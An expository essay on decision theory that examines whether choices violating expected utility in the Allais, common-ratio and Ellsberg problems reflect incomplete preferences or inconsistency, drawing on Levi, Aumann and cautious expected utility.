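# Do violations of expected utility reveal incomplete preferences or inconsistency?

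## The axioms and the choices that break them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. An agent who fits the theory assigns every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this rule in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few axioms about preference in 1947, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to situations where the agent isn't given the probabilities.

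Since the 1950s, economists have known of short choice problems in which many people pick options that no utility function can explain. These people may be inconsistent, or they may have had no settled preference between some of the options and picked one because they were asked to. If they are inconsistent, they have something to correct, which may not be true if they are only undecided. Anyone who infers utilities from choices will also make errors if they mistake an arbitrary pick for a preference. The same ambiguity now arises for language models, which researchers test with similar problems.

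### Lotteries and axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, or p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Savage (1972) retells Bernoulli's example of this in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A pauper holds a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but the pauper can reasonably sell it for 9,000.

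Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, works from a compact set of axioms that Milton Friedman and Savage published in 1952. Spelled out, they come to four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo she prefers Rome, prefers Oslo, or judges them equally good, and "I can't say" is not a fourth possibility.
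- Transitivity: if she likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
- Continuity: if she prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle. For someone who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to nothing, there is some chance of winning $100 that she values the same as $10 in hand.
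- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If she prefers a bicycle to a television, she prefers a coin flip for a bicycle or an umbrella to a coin flip for a television or an umbrella.

Theorists call the combination of completeness and transitivity "ordering". The central theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all of these axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Like a temperature scale, that function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so an analyst can take any two outcomes the agent doesn't rank equally, set the utility of the worse one to 0 and the better one to 1, and solve for the rest.

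Most of the controversy has been about the independence axiom, which is usually defended with a coin-toss example. In the version Machina (1990) gives in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, you must choose between two lotteries before a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, you get the lottery you chose, and if it lands tails, you get the same prize whichever you chose. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so it seems sensible to choose as you would have without the coin. This is an argument about how people ought to choose, but Machina observes that it did much to persuade economists to adopt expected utility theory as a description of how people do choose.

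The coin story also treats a two-stage gamble as identical to a single lottery with the same final chances. The two are identical by definition in the mathematics of mixtures, but Mongin cautions that real agents may be unable or unwilling to treat them that way.

Savage needed an axiom that did not mention probabilities. His options, called acts, assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. Under his sure-thing principle, outcomes that two acts share in some event should not affect the choice between them. He introduced the idea with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. The sure-thing principle and independence are not mathematically equivalent, though Mongin shows that participants in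 the debates of the early 1950s often conflated them. The usual choices in the problem those debates made famous violate both.

### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised that problem in 1952, the year he and his allies clashed with Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson over expected utility at a conference in Paris. His amounts were in francs, but later experimenters adopted a dollar version, in which the subject makes two choices. One is between A, $1 million for certain, and B, a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The other is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. C and D otherwise pay nothing.

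Many people choose A and D. To see the conflict, set u($0) = 0 and u($5M) = 1, and write v for the utility of $1 million. Preferring A to B means

v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so 0.11v > 0.10, so v > 10/11.

Preferring D to C means

0.10 > 0.11v, so v < 10/11.

No number is both above and below 10/11, so no utility function fits these choices, however cautious or greedy the person is. The opposite pair, B and C, also fits no utility function, because it reverses both inequalities.

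The figure 10/11 has a simple origin, which shows up if a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides the prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5M | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the subject takes. Without those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $1 million for sure and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. The sure-thing principle therefore implies that anyone who takes A should also take C.

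How many people violate the theory here depends heavily on the set-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an early experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects chose A and D. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko's *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* pools 9,152 observations from 83 experiments. In one of those experiments, with 236 people and imaginary millions at stake, about 44% chose A and D, about 7% chose B and C, and the remaining half were consistent with expected utility. The effect can nearly vanish with small prizes. In one laboratory study, 5% of subjects violated the theory when such prizes were hypothetical and 8% when they were real. B and C can even be more common than A and D when the riskier option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes.

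Blavatskyy and colleagues call the paradox fragile, and these numbers support that. But if people had answered at random, all four combinations of answers would have been equally common, and the pooled data rule that out in all but nine of the 83 experiments.

### The common-ratio problem

Allais also suggested a second kind of counterexample, without the large block of shared prizes. Arlo-Costa, Dutt and colleagues describe a familiar version in *The Description/Experience Gap in the Case of Uncertainty* (2011). Subjects choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many choose the sure $3,000 in the first case and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

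Both chances in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first, so the ratio between them is the same, which gives the common ratio effect its name. Set u($0) = 0 and u($4,000) = 1. Preferring the sure $3,000 requires u($3,000) > 0.8. Preferring the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000 requires 0.20 > 0.25 × u($3,000), which means u($3,000) < 0.8. The second problem is equivalent to a 25% chance of facing the first problem and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so independence requires the subject to have the same preference in both.

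### The probability triangle

Economists often draw these problems in a triangle, which makes it easy to see what expected utility rules out. In the Allais problem, the three outcomes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best. The remaining probability belongs to the middle outcome, so every lottery over the three outcomes is a point in a right-angled triangle. The bottom-left corner, at the right angle, is $1 million for certain. The top corner is a certain $5 million, and the bottom-right corner is certain to give nothing. Moving up or to the left always improves the lottery, because it shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

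An indifference line joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Call the horizontal coordinate p and the vertical coordinate q. The expected utility of a lottery is then q + (1 − p − q)v, and holding that sum at a constant k gives

q = (k − v)/(1 − v) + [v/(1 − v)]p.

Because probabilities enter expected utility only as multipliers, this is the equation of a straight line, with slope v/(1 − v). The constant k affects only the line's height, so all the indifference lines are parallel. A steeper slope goes with more risk aversion, since the agent needs a bigger rise in the chance of the best outcome to make up for a given rise in the chance of the worst. The slope of one line is therefore enough to determine the agent's preferences over the whole triangle.

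In the Allais problem, A is at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The segments from A to B and from C to D both have a slope of 10. An agent whose indifference lines are steeper than that prefers A to B and C to D, while one whose lines are flatter prefers B and D. The slope v/(1 − v) equals 10 when v is 10/11, which matches the threshold from the algebra. The common-ratio problem has the same geometry, with two parallel segments of slope 4, one a quarter the length of the other.

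Someone who really prefers both A and D must have steep indifference curves near the bottom-left corner and flatter ones towards the bottom right. Machina calls this pattern "fanning out". His intuition is that the better the prize people would get if a coin landed heads, the less willing they are to gamble over what they get if it lands tails. A person holding B has an 89% chance of $1 million and would hate to end up with nothing, whereas a person holding D expected nothing anyway.

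Drawing any such map takes completeness for granted. It assumes that the agent can compare every lottery in the triangle with every other.

### Ellsberg's urn

In the Allais problem the probabilities are given and the utilities will not fit. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found a problem in which the trouble lies with the probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion nobody reveals. The subject draws one ball and may bet on its colour:

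| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. The chance of black alone could be anything from zero to two in three.

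Suppose the subject has a single probability for each colour. Preferring red to black means P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality, whatever probability the subject gives to yellow. The choices also break the sure-thing principle directly, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

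The argument assumes only that the subject has one set of probabilities and prefers a better chance of $100 to a worse one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even theories that drop independence cannot account for these choices if they still reduce every bet to a lottery with definite probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described the behaviour as "deliberate and orderly", and he thought that many reasonable people had no wish to conform to Savage's axioms in such cases.

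### From choices to preferences

The axioms concern preferences, but the experimenter sees only choices. All three contradictions therefore depend on an assumption linking the two. To get from "she took A" to "v > 10/11", one has to assume that she took A because she strictly preferred it. Mongin notes that Allais and his opponents shared this assumption without stating it. Seidenfeld (1988) states it in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, writing that the Allais and Ellsberg choices violate the sure-thing principle "if we grant that choice reveals preference". Arlo-Costa and colleagues attach the same condition to the common-ratio problem.

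A forced choice of A over B shows at most that the subject does not prefer B. What follows from that depends on whether her preferences are complete. If they are, A is at least as good to her as B, so v is at least 10/11. Her choice of D likewise shows that v is at most 10/11. Both can be true only if v is exactly 10/11 and she is indifferent in both pairs, an exception that Blavatskyy and colleagues mention. It would be a strange coincidence if 44% of a sample had exactly that utility for $1 million.

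Without completeness, the argument fails at an earlier step. A subject who does not prefer B may still not regard A as at least as good, because she may not have ranked the two. Her choice then puts no bound on v. The philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of choice on this possibility. In *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (1986), he holds that assessments of expected utility need not order the options.

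The founders of the theory knew that completeness was a questionable axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid was an appropriate idealisation. Savage conceded that asking people to choose is an inadequate test of preference, since a person who regards two acts as equivalent will still choose one of them. He suggested adding a tiny bonus to one act or the other. If the person chooses whichever act has the bonus, they were indifferent. He also considered letting some pairs of acts go unranked, which would respect people's "sensations of indecision or vacillation", but guessed that the idea would lead nowhere. He objected to settling the matter by asking people what they feel, because he wanted to define preference by decisions alone.

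The contradictions also depend on the subject believing the odds, in problems that state them, and caring only about money in all of the problems. For someone who would reproach herself for years after turning down a certain million and getting nothing, that outcome of B is worse than just getting no money.

If those premises hold, four explanations remain. The subject's preferences may be incomplete, so that at least one of her choices did not express a preference. She may have complete and stable preferences that do not fit expected utility, such as caring more about a rise in the chance of winning a prize from 99% to 100% than about a rise from 10% to 11%. She may have made a mistake that she would correct once she saw the conflict, as Savage did with his answers to Allais. Or her choices may be partly random, so she might answer the same question differently tomorrow.

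## How incomplete preferences can produce the Allais pattern

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He wrote that others were just as inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found this one hard to accept even as a rule for how people should choose.

Aumann built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without the completeness axiom. In his theory, a single utility function no longer captures everything about the agent's preferences. It can still give the better option a higher number whenever she has a preference. But any two numbers can be ranked, so the function also ranks options between which she has no preference at all, and the function alone doesn't show which rankings reflect a preference. The mathematics is also more delicate. In a correction to *Utility Theory without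 the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and repaired it with a stronger continuity assumption.

### Agreement across a set of utility functions

The modern solution is to use many utility functions at once. In the multi-utility theorem that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, an agent regards lottery p as at least as good as lottery q exactly when

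EU(p; u) ≥ EU(q; u) for every utility function u in a set U,

where EU(p; u) is the expected utility of p calculated with u. If the two sides are equal under every function, she is indifferent. If p comes out ahead under some functions and q under others, she has not ranked them. The set works like a committee that acts only on unanimous votes. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a similar device from multi-criteria decision-making, in which an analyst ranks the options from two points of view and keeps only the comparisons that both rankings share.

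Any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness have such a set, provided the prizes meet a technical condition, which sums of money between $0 and $5 million do. The set is unique except for changes that don't affect any comparison, such as adding an average of two functions already in it.

This partial ranking obeys independence. Mix p and q with the same third lottery r, so that each keeps a share λ of the mixture. Under any one function u, the expected utilities of the two mixtures are

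λEU(p; u) + (1 − λ)EU(r; u) and λEU(q; u) + (1 − λ)EU(r; u).

The terms for r are identical, so they cancel, and dividing by λ gives back the original comparison between p and q. This holds for each function, so mixing in r doesn't change whether the functions are unanimous.

Suppose someone facing the Allais problem is sure that she prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing, but can't say exactly how good $1 million is compared with the other two outcomes. On the same scale as before, she has ruled out values of v, the utility of $1 million, below 0.85 or above 0.95, and has no view about the values in between. Her range includes the threshold of 10/11, about 0.909.

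| Option | Expected utility if v = 0.85 | Expected utility if v = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1M for certain | 0.8500 | 0.9500 |
| B: 10% $5M, 89% $1M, 1% nothing | 0.8565 | 0.9455 |
| C: 11% $1M | 0.0935 | 0.1045 |
| D: 10% $5M | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

B is better than A and D is better than C at the bottom of the range, but both comparisons reverse at the top. She therefore hasn't ranked A against B or C against D.

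She isn't indifferent either. If she were, Savage's tiny bonus would make her prefer the option it was added to, and it doesn't. Suppose someone improves B by shifting some of its 89% chance of $1 million to $5 million. At v = 0.95, B's expected utility is 0.0045 lower than A's, and each percentage point shifted adds only 0.0005. Nine percentage points would have to be shifted before B's expected utility was at least as high as A's across the whole range.

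She also ranks either both pairs or neither, because both comparisons depend on whether v is above or below 10/11. If she ranks both, she does so in the direction the sure-thing principle requires. If she ranks neither, all four combinations of choices are open to her. Incomplete preferences of this kind therefore allow her to choose A and D, but they don't by themselves explain why so many people do.

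### Levi's theory

Levi adds a second test, which the agent applies when expected utility does not settle the choice. He developed the theory from 1974 onwards as an account of ideal rationality, so he meant it for agents with unlimited time and brainpower as well as for ordinary people.

The agent starts with a set of permissible utility functions and a set of permissible probability functions, meaning those she has not ruled out for calculating expected utilities. In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) rejects the view that these sets represent uncertainty about which function is the true one. He borrows a character, Miss Julie, from the philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin. She hesitates between a 90% and a 10% probability that a certain tennis player will win a match. If exactly one of those figures were true and she thought each equally likely to be the true one,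 her probability that he wins would be the single number 50%.

Utilities would collapse to a single value in the same way. Someone who treated 0.85 and 0.95 as two equally likely guesses at the true v could average them to 0.90, which is below 10/11, and choose B and D. For Levi, permissible functions are neither true nor false, so there is no true v to estimate by averaging. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) complains that his opponents keep confusing an unsettled judgment with a settled one that nobody has measured precisely. He does require every weighted average of two permissible utility functions to be permissible too, so the agent in the example has a whole range of values for v, not just the two endpoints.

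Next, she discards every option that is not E-admissible. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility of all those available under at least one permissible pair of utility and probability functions. This rule can discard an option that she doesn't rank below any other. Suppose X has an expected utility of 10 under one permissible utility function and 0 under another, Y has 0 and 10, and Z has 4 under both. She doesn't rank Z below X or Y, since Z does better than X under the second function and better than Y under the first. But X or Y does better than Z under each function and under any weighted average of the two, so Z is not E-admissible.

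If several options remain, she may use a secondary criterion to pick among them. Levi's usual example is security, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, but he does not require it. An agent who does not care about security may take any E-admissible option. Whichever she takes, her choice does not express a preference for it over the other E-admissible options.

The theory can account for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problems. The agent regards every probability of black that the urn allows, from zero to two in three, as permissible. In the first problem, a $100 bet on red has an expected payoff of about $33, and the same bet on black has an expected payoff of anywhere from $0 to $67. In the second, the figure is $67 for "black or yellow" and from $33 to $100 for "red or yellow". Both bets in each problem are E-admissible. If she chooses the bet whose lowest expected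 payoff is higher, she takes red in the first problem and "black or yellow" in the second, as most people do.

A critic might object that no single probability of black justifies both bets. Levi replies that she faces two separate problems and need not use the same permissible probability in both. He treats the case differently if she must choose a package of two bets, one from each problem, because she then makes a single choice among four packages. Two of these, red with "black or yellow" and black with "red or yellow", pay exactly $100 whatever the colour of the ball, so she cannot use security to choose between them.

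### Levi's treatment of the Allais problem

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, gives the Allais problem to a Mr. Unsurething, who draws from an urn with one red ball, 89 white ones and ten blue ones. He knows all the probabilities, so any indecision must come from his utilities. He has not decided whether going from nothing to $1 million is more than ten times as valuable as going from $1 million to $5 million. The ratio of these two values is v/(1 − v), which is also the slope of the indifference lines in the probability triangle. If v is between 0.85 and 0.95, the ratio is between about 5.7 and 19.

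A and B are then both E-admissible, and so are C and D. Unsurething therefore chooses by security, comparing the worst cases first. At worst, A gives him $1 million and B gives him nothing, so he takes A. C and D can both leave him with nothing, so he compares their second-worst cases. Levi says D's is better, so Unsurething takes D. The sure-thing principle constrains his preferences, and he has chosen A without preferring it to B and D without preferring it to C, so he has not violated it.

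Levi thinks it absurd to demand that Unsurething settle on a ratio before choosing. He may have no reason to favour one answer, and picking one just to count as rational would be arbitrary. Levi compares him to Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man has to act, but his choice need not settle which option was better. Levi points out that Allais required a rational person to order all the options, and thinks this was the mistake. Both Levi and Seidenfeld would rather give up that requirement than the sure-thing principle.

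The step from C and D to "the second-worst case" is less innocent than it looks. It depends on what counts as a case.

| Option | Different payoffs, worst first | Ticket groups, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| C | nothing, $1M | nothing, $1M, $1M |
| D | nothing, $5M | nothing, nothing, $5M |

If each different payoff counts as one case, the second-worst case is $1 million for C and $5 million for D, so the agent chooses D. If each of the three ticket groups (1, 2–11 and 12–100) counts as one case, D pays nothing in two cases and C in only one. The second-worst case is then $1 million for C and nothing for D, so the agent chooses C. Counting all one hundred tickets separately also favors C, because 89 tickets pay nothing under C and 90 under D. The agent chooses A over B under every division, because A's worst case is always $1 million and B's is nothing. Dividing by ticket group or by single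 ticket therefore leads to A and C, which any value of v above 10/11 would also explain.

Levi's table has a column for each colour of ball. Comparing the options colour by colour favours C, because C pays nothing only if the ball is white, while D pays nothing if it is red or white. His conclusion that D has the better second-worst case holds only if he counts payoffs rather than colours, and he gives no reason there for doing so. The explanation of the common-ratio problem has the same weakness. The sure $3,000 is better on security, but the 20% chance of $4,000 beats the 25% chance of $3,000 only if the agent counts payoffs.

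Counting payoffs is hard to defend as a rule for a rational person, because it can make her reject an option after it has been improved. Suppose someone improves D by replacing a one-in-a-million chance of nothing with the same chance of $1. The new option stochastically dominates D, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching some. But its second-worst payoff is now $1, far below C's $1 million, so an agent who counts payoffs switches to C. Counting tickets avoids this problem, since raising the prize on a ticket can only help, but it leads to A and C rather than A and D.

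Levi uses "security" differently in his two examples. Every bet on Ellsberg's urn can pay nothing, so he has to compare the lowest expected payoffs there, whereas in the Allais problem he compares the payoffs themselves. If Unsurething went by the lowest expected utility in the table above, he would choose B over A (0.8565 against 0.85) and D over C (0.10 against 0.0935).

To rescue the explanation, we could suppose that an agent compares the worst payoffs and, if they tie, chooses the option with the biggest prize. She would choose A and D however the possibilities were divided, and the extra dollar would not stop her choosing D. Or we could suppose that she stops after comparing the worst payoffs and chooses arbitrarily between C and D. That version permits A and D but doesn't explain why people would choose that pair more often than A and C. Picking the secondary criterion after seeing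 what people chose explains little, because some criterion will fit almost any pattern. The account needs evidence that people are undecided in these problems and that they use the same criterion elsewhere.

### What a two-stage rule gives up

Levi presents his theory as giving up ordering but keeping the rest of expected utility theory. The philosopher Katie Steele disputes this in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007). She finds good reasons to represent some beliefs by sets of probabilities, and agrees that such sets can make the usual Ellsberg choices permissible. But permissibility does not explain why someone would favour one particular bet in each problem. Levi needs his secondary criterion to explain that, and he regards it as a harmless way of breaking ties. Steele also finds a rule of this kind plausible, but argues that it departs from expected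 utility theory more seriously than a violation of ordering does.

Suppose an agent is choosing among three options, P, Q and R, and has two permissible utility functions, along with their averages. From highest to lowest expected utility, the order is R, P, Q under the first function and P, Q, R under the second. The worst payoff is nothing for P, $100 for Q and $50 for R.

- Offered P and Q, she takes P, which is better under both functions.
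- Offered Q and R, she finds both E-admissible and takes Q, which is more secure.
- Offered R and P, she again finds both E-admissible and takes R for its security.

Her choices form a cycle. When all three options are available, she rules out Q because P always beats it, and then chooses R over P. So she chooses Q when only Q and R are available, but adding P, which she doesn't choose, changes her choice to R.

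None of this follows from incompleteness alone. An agent who has not ranked two options might toss a coin or stick with whatever she already has. The circle comes from applying two standards in sequence, one that ignores security and one based only on security. One could reply that the circle is only in her choices, and that her incomplete preferences contain none. That reply is consistent with Levi's view, but it protects the axioms by applying them to fewer of her choices. The independence of her preferences does not limit her choices between options she has not ranked, and every choice in the Allais problem is of that kind.

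### Cautious expected utility

Economists have found a way of filling the gaps in an incomplete ranking without going in circles. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, also start with a set of utility functions. Their agent calculates the certainty equivalent of a lottery under each function, which is the sure amount of money that has the same utility as the lottery. She then values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. In symbols,

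V(p) = the lowest value of c(p, u) over all u in the set,

where c(p, u) is the certainty equivalent of p under u. They give the example of an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. Someone might find anything between $3,500 and $4,500 a plausible valuation and, when asked what she would pay, answer $3,500 at most.

Two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, are enough to produce A and D. Both equal 0 at $0 and 1 at $5 million. At $1 million, u₁ is 0.95 and u₂ is 0.5. At $50,000, u₂ is 0.1. Each function is linear between its given points.

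| Option | Certainty equivalent under u₁ | Certainty equivalent under u₂ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| B | about $995,000 | $1,360,000 | about $995,000 |
| C | $110,000 | $27,500 | $27,500 |
| D | about $105,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

For example, the entry for D under u₂ is $50,000 because a 10% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.10, and u₂ reaches 0.10 at $50,000. C has an expected utility of 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055. Since u₂ is a straight line from $0 to $50,000, the entry for C is 55% of $50,000, or $27,500. The agent chooses A over B and D over C.

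An agent who used only u₁ would choose A and C, and one who used only u₂ would choose B and D. The mixed pattern arises because the lowest valuation of B comes from u₁ and the lowest valuations of C and D come from u₂. If the same function gave the lowest valuation of every lottery, the agent would behave like an expected utility maximiser with that function.

For the agent to choose D, the functions in the set must disagree about the value of smaller sums such as $50,000, as well as about the value of $1 million. Suppose they differed only in v, which ran from 0.85 to 0.95 as before, with straight lines from $0 to $1 million and from there to $5 million. C would be worth $110,000 under all of them, and D would be worth about $105,000 at its lowest. The agent would choose A and C. People may find disagreement about $50,000 an odd source of the Allais pattern, since nobody in the problem can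 win that amount.

The agent is attracted to certainty because she measures the value of every option in money. A sure million is worth $1 million under every utility function, so caution never lowers its value, but it does lower the value of any lottery on which the functions disagree. A rule that used the lowest expected utility would lack this feature and would also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. With utilities fixed at 0 for nothing and 1 for $5 million, Unsurething chose B and D under that rule. If the analyst instead gives $1 million a utility of 1 and lets the utility of $5 million vary, he chooses A and C under the same rule, although nothing about him has changed.

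Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues replace independence with a weaker axiom, negative certainty independence, which Dillenberger introduced in 2010. If the agent likes a lottery at least as much as a sure amount, she must still do so after both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. But if she prefers the sure amount, she may switch to the lottery once mixing removes the certainty. Together with a few basic conditions, including completeness and transitivity, this axiom is equivalent to the cautious rule. The axiom allows her to choose A and D but not B and C. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also fit the common-ratio problem with two standard utility functions. The 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,904 to their agent, so she takes the sure $3,000. The 20% chance of $4,000 is worth about $535 and the 25% chance of $3,000 about $530, so she switches to the larger prize.

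### Two descriptions of the same choices

The cautious agent may have begun with incomplete preferences. Suppose she ranks one lottery above another only when all her utility functions agree, and takes the sure amount when they disagree about a lottery and a sure amount. The two functions above disagree about whether C is better than a certain $30,000, since C is worth only $27,500 under u₂, so she takes the money. D is worth at least $50,000 under both functions, so she prefers D to the $30,000. For her completed ranking to be transitive, she must then rank D above C, even though neither is certain and her functions disagree about which is better.

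Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that any incomplete ranking that satisfies independence and some mild conditions has exactly one "cautious completion". This is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all the original comparisons and resolves doubts in favour of sure amounts. It values lotteries by the cautious rule, using the same set of utility functions that described the incomplete ranking. Because it is transitive, an agent who follows it avoids the circle of choices that Levi's two stages can produce, but it violates independence in the Allais problem.

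Preferences can also be incomplete because some options are hard to evaluate, even when the agent's values are settled. In Valenzuela-Stookey's (2020) *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, the agent has a single utility function but struggles to evaluate options with many different outcomes. If an option has too many outcomes, she knows only that it is at least as good as certain simpler options and no better than certain other simple options. If she is cautious, she values it as highly as the best simple option that it matches or beats in every state.

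This can also lead her to choose A and D. Suppose she can evaluate options with two different outcomes but not three, each ticket is a state, and v is 0.85. B has three outcomes. The best two-outcome option that B always matches or beats pays nothing on ticket 1 and $1 million on all the others. That option is worth 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.8415, less than A's 0.85, so she takes A. C and D have two outcomes each, so she can see that D is better, at 0.10 against 0.0935. If she could evaluate B, she would find that it is worth 0.8565 and take it. She is undecided only about A and B, and does prefer D to C, whereas with a set of utility functions she would have ranked neither pair.

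An agent who follows the cautious rule need not have been undecided about anything. V gives every lottery a dollar value, so it ranks all lotteries and represents a complete preference. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state that the behaviour of someone who resolves her doubts cautiously is "indistinguishable" from that of someone who always had complete preferences of this form.

An analyst can extract an incomplete ranking even from the choices of a person who has never hesitated, by keeping only the preferences that persist under every possible mixing with a third lottery. The remaining preferences satisfy independence, and theorists often interpret them as the comparisons she is confident about. They exclude A over B, because independence would then require C over D, and she chose D. But the calculation would give the same result if she simply liked certainty. An experimenter who has only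 her choices cannot tell whether she was unsure what $1 million was worth to her or had definite tastes that violate independence.

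## What each explanation predicts

Two single choices can't distinguish between the explanations. Further observations might, if each explanation is specific enough to predict them. Incompleteness is already specified as a set of permissible utility functions and some way of picking an option when those functions rank the options differently, but the three other explanations still need to be specified.

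### Stable preferences of another form

Cautious expected utility is one theory of complete preferences that violate independence. A better-known one is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982 and which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later built into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. The agent has an ordinary utility function, but she also distorts probabilities. List a lottery's outcomes from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. She values the lottery at

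w(p₁)u(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)]u(x₂) + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)]u(xₙ),

where w is a weighting function that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. Weighting each probability separately would be simpler, but Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, point out that theories of that kind violate either stochastic dominance or transitivity.

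In the Allais problem, with v as the utility of $1 million, preferring A to B now requires

v > w(0.10) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]v,

and preferring D to C requires w(0.10) > w(0.11)v. Some value of v satisfies both conditions exactly when

1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

The step from 99% to certainty must matter more to her than the step from 10% to 11%. She will choose A and D every time, because she is neither confused nor undecided.

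The common-ratio choices require w(0.8) < u($3,000) < w(0.20)/w(0.25), on a scale where $4,000 has a utility of 1. A common weighting function in this literature is w(p) = p^σ/(p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ). With σ = 0.7, the lower limit is about 0.68 and the upper about 0.87. If her utility for money is x^0.8, then u($3,000) is about 0.79, so she takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

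Some weighting functions don't have this effect. With w(p) = p², both limits are 0.64 and the common-ratio pattern is impossible, though the Allais pattern is still possible. Burghart and colleagues found that about a third of their participants had preferences of this general type, which stay the same when both options are mixed with the worst outcome but violate independence in other ways. Another third satisfied independence.

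Even an agent whose weights allow the common-ratio pattern will seldom show it if the experimenter picks the numbers blindly. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested one such agent on 3,645 versions of the problem, and she reversed her preference in only 383. In the rest, one option was good enough that she chose it both times. A few choices that fit expected utility are therefore weak evidence against stable preferences of this kind.

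### Mistakes

On this explanation, the chooser has a utility function, but at least one of her answers doesn't match it. If so, then on reflection she would accept independence as a rule for her own choices, agree that it covers these two problems, and conclude that one of her answers was wrong. Someone with rank-dependent preferences would reject independence, because she thinks certainty deserves the extra weight she gives it. An undecided person could accept independence and agree that it applies, but deny that she made an error, because her answers didn't express preferences.

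A changed answer doesn't by itself show which explanation is right. A subject might change her answer to please the experimenter, or because she is picking arbitrarily for a second time. Experiments that ask people to reconsider therefore need to record why they changed their answers.

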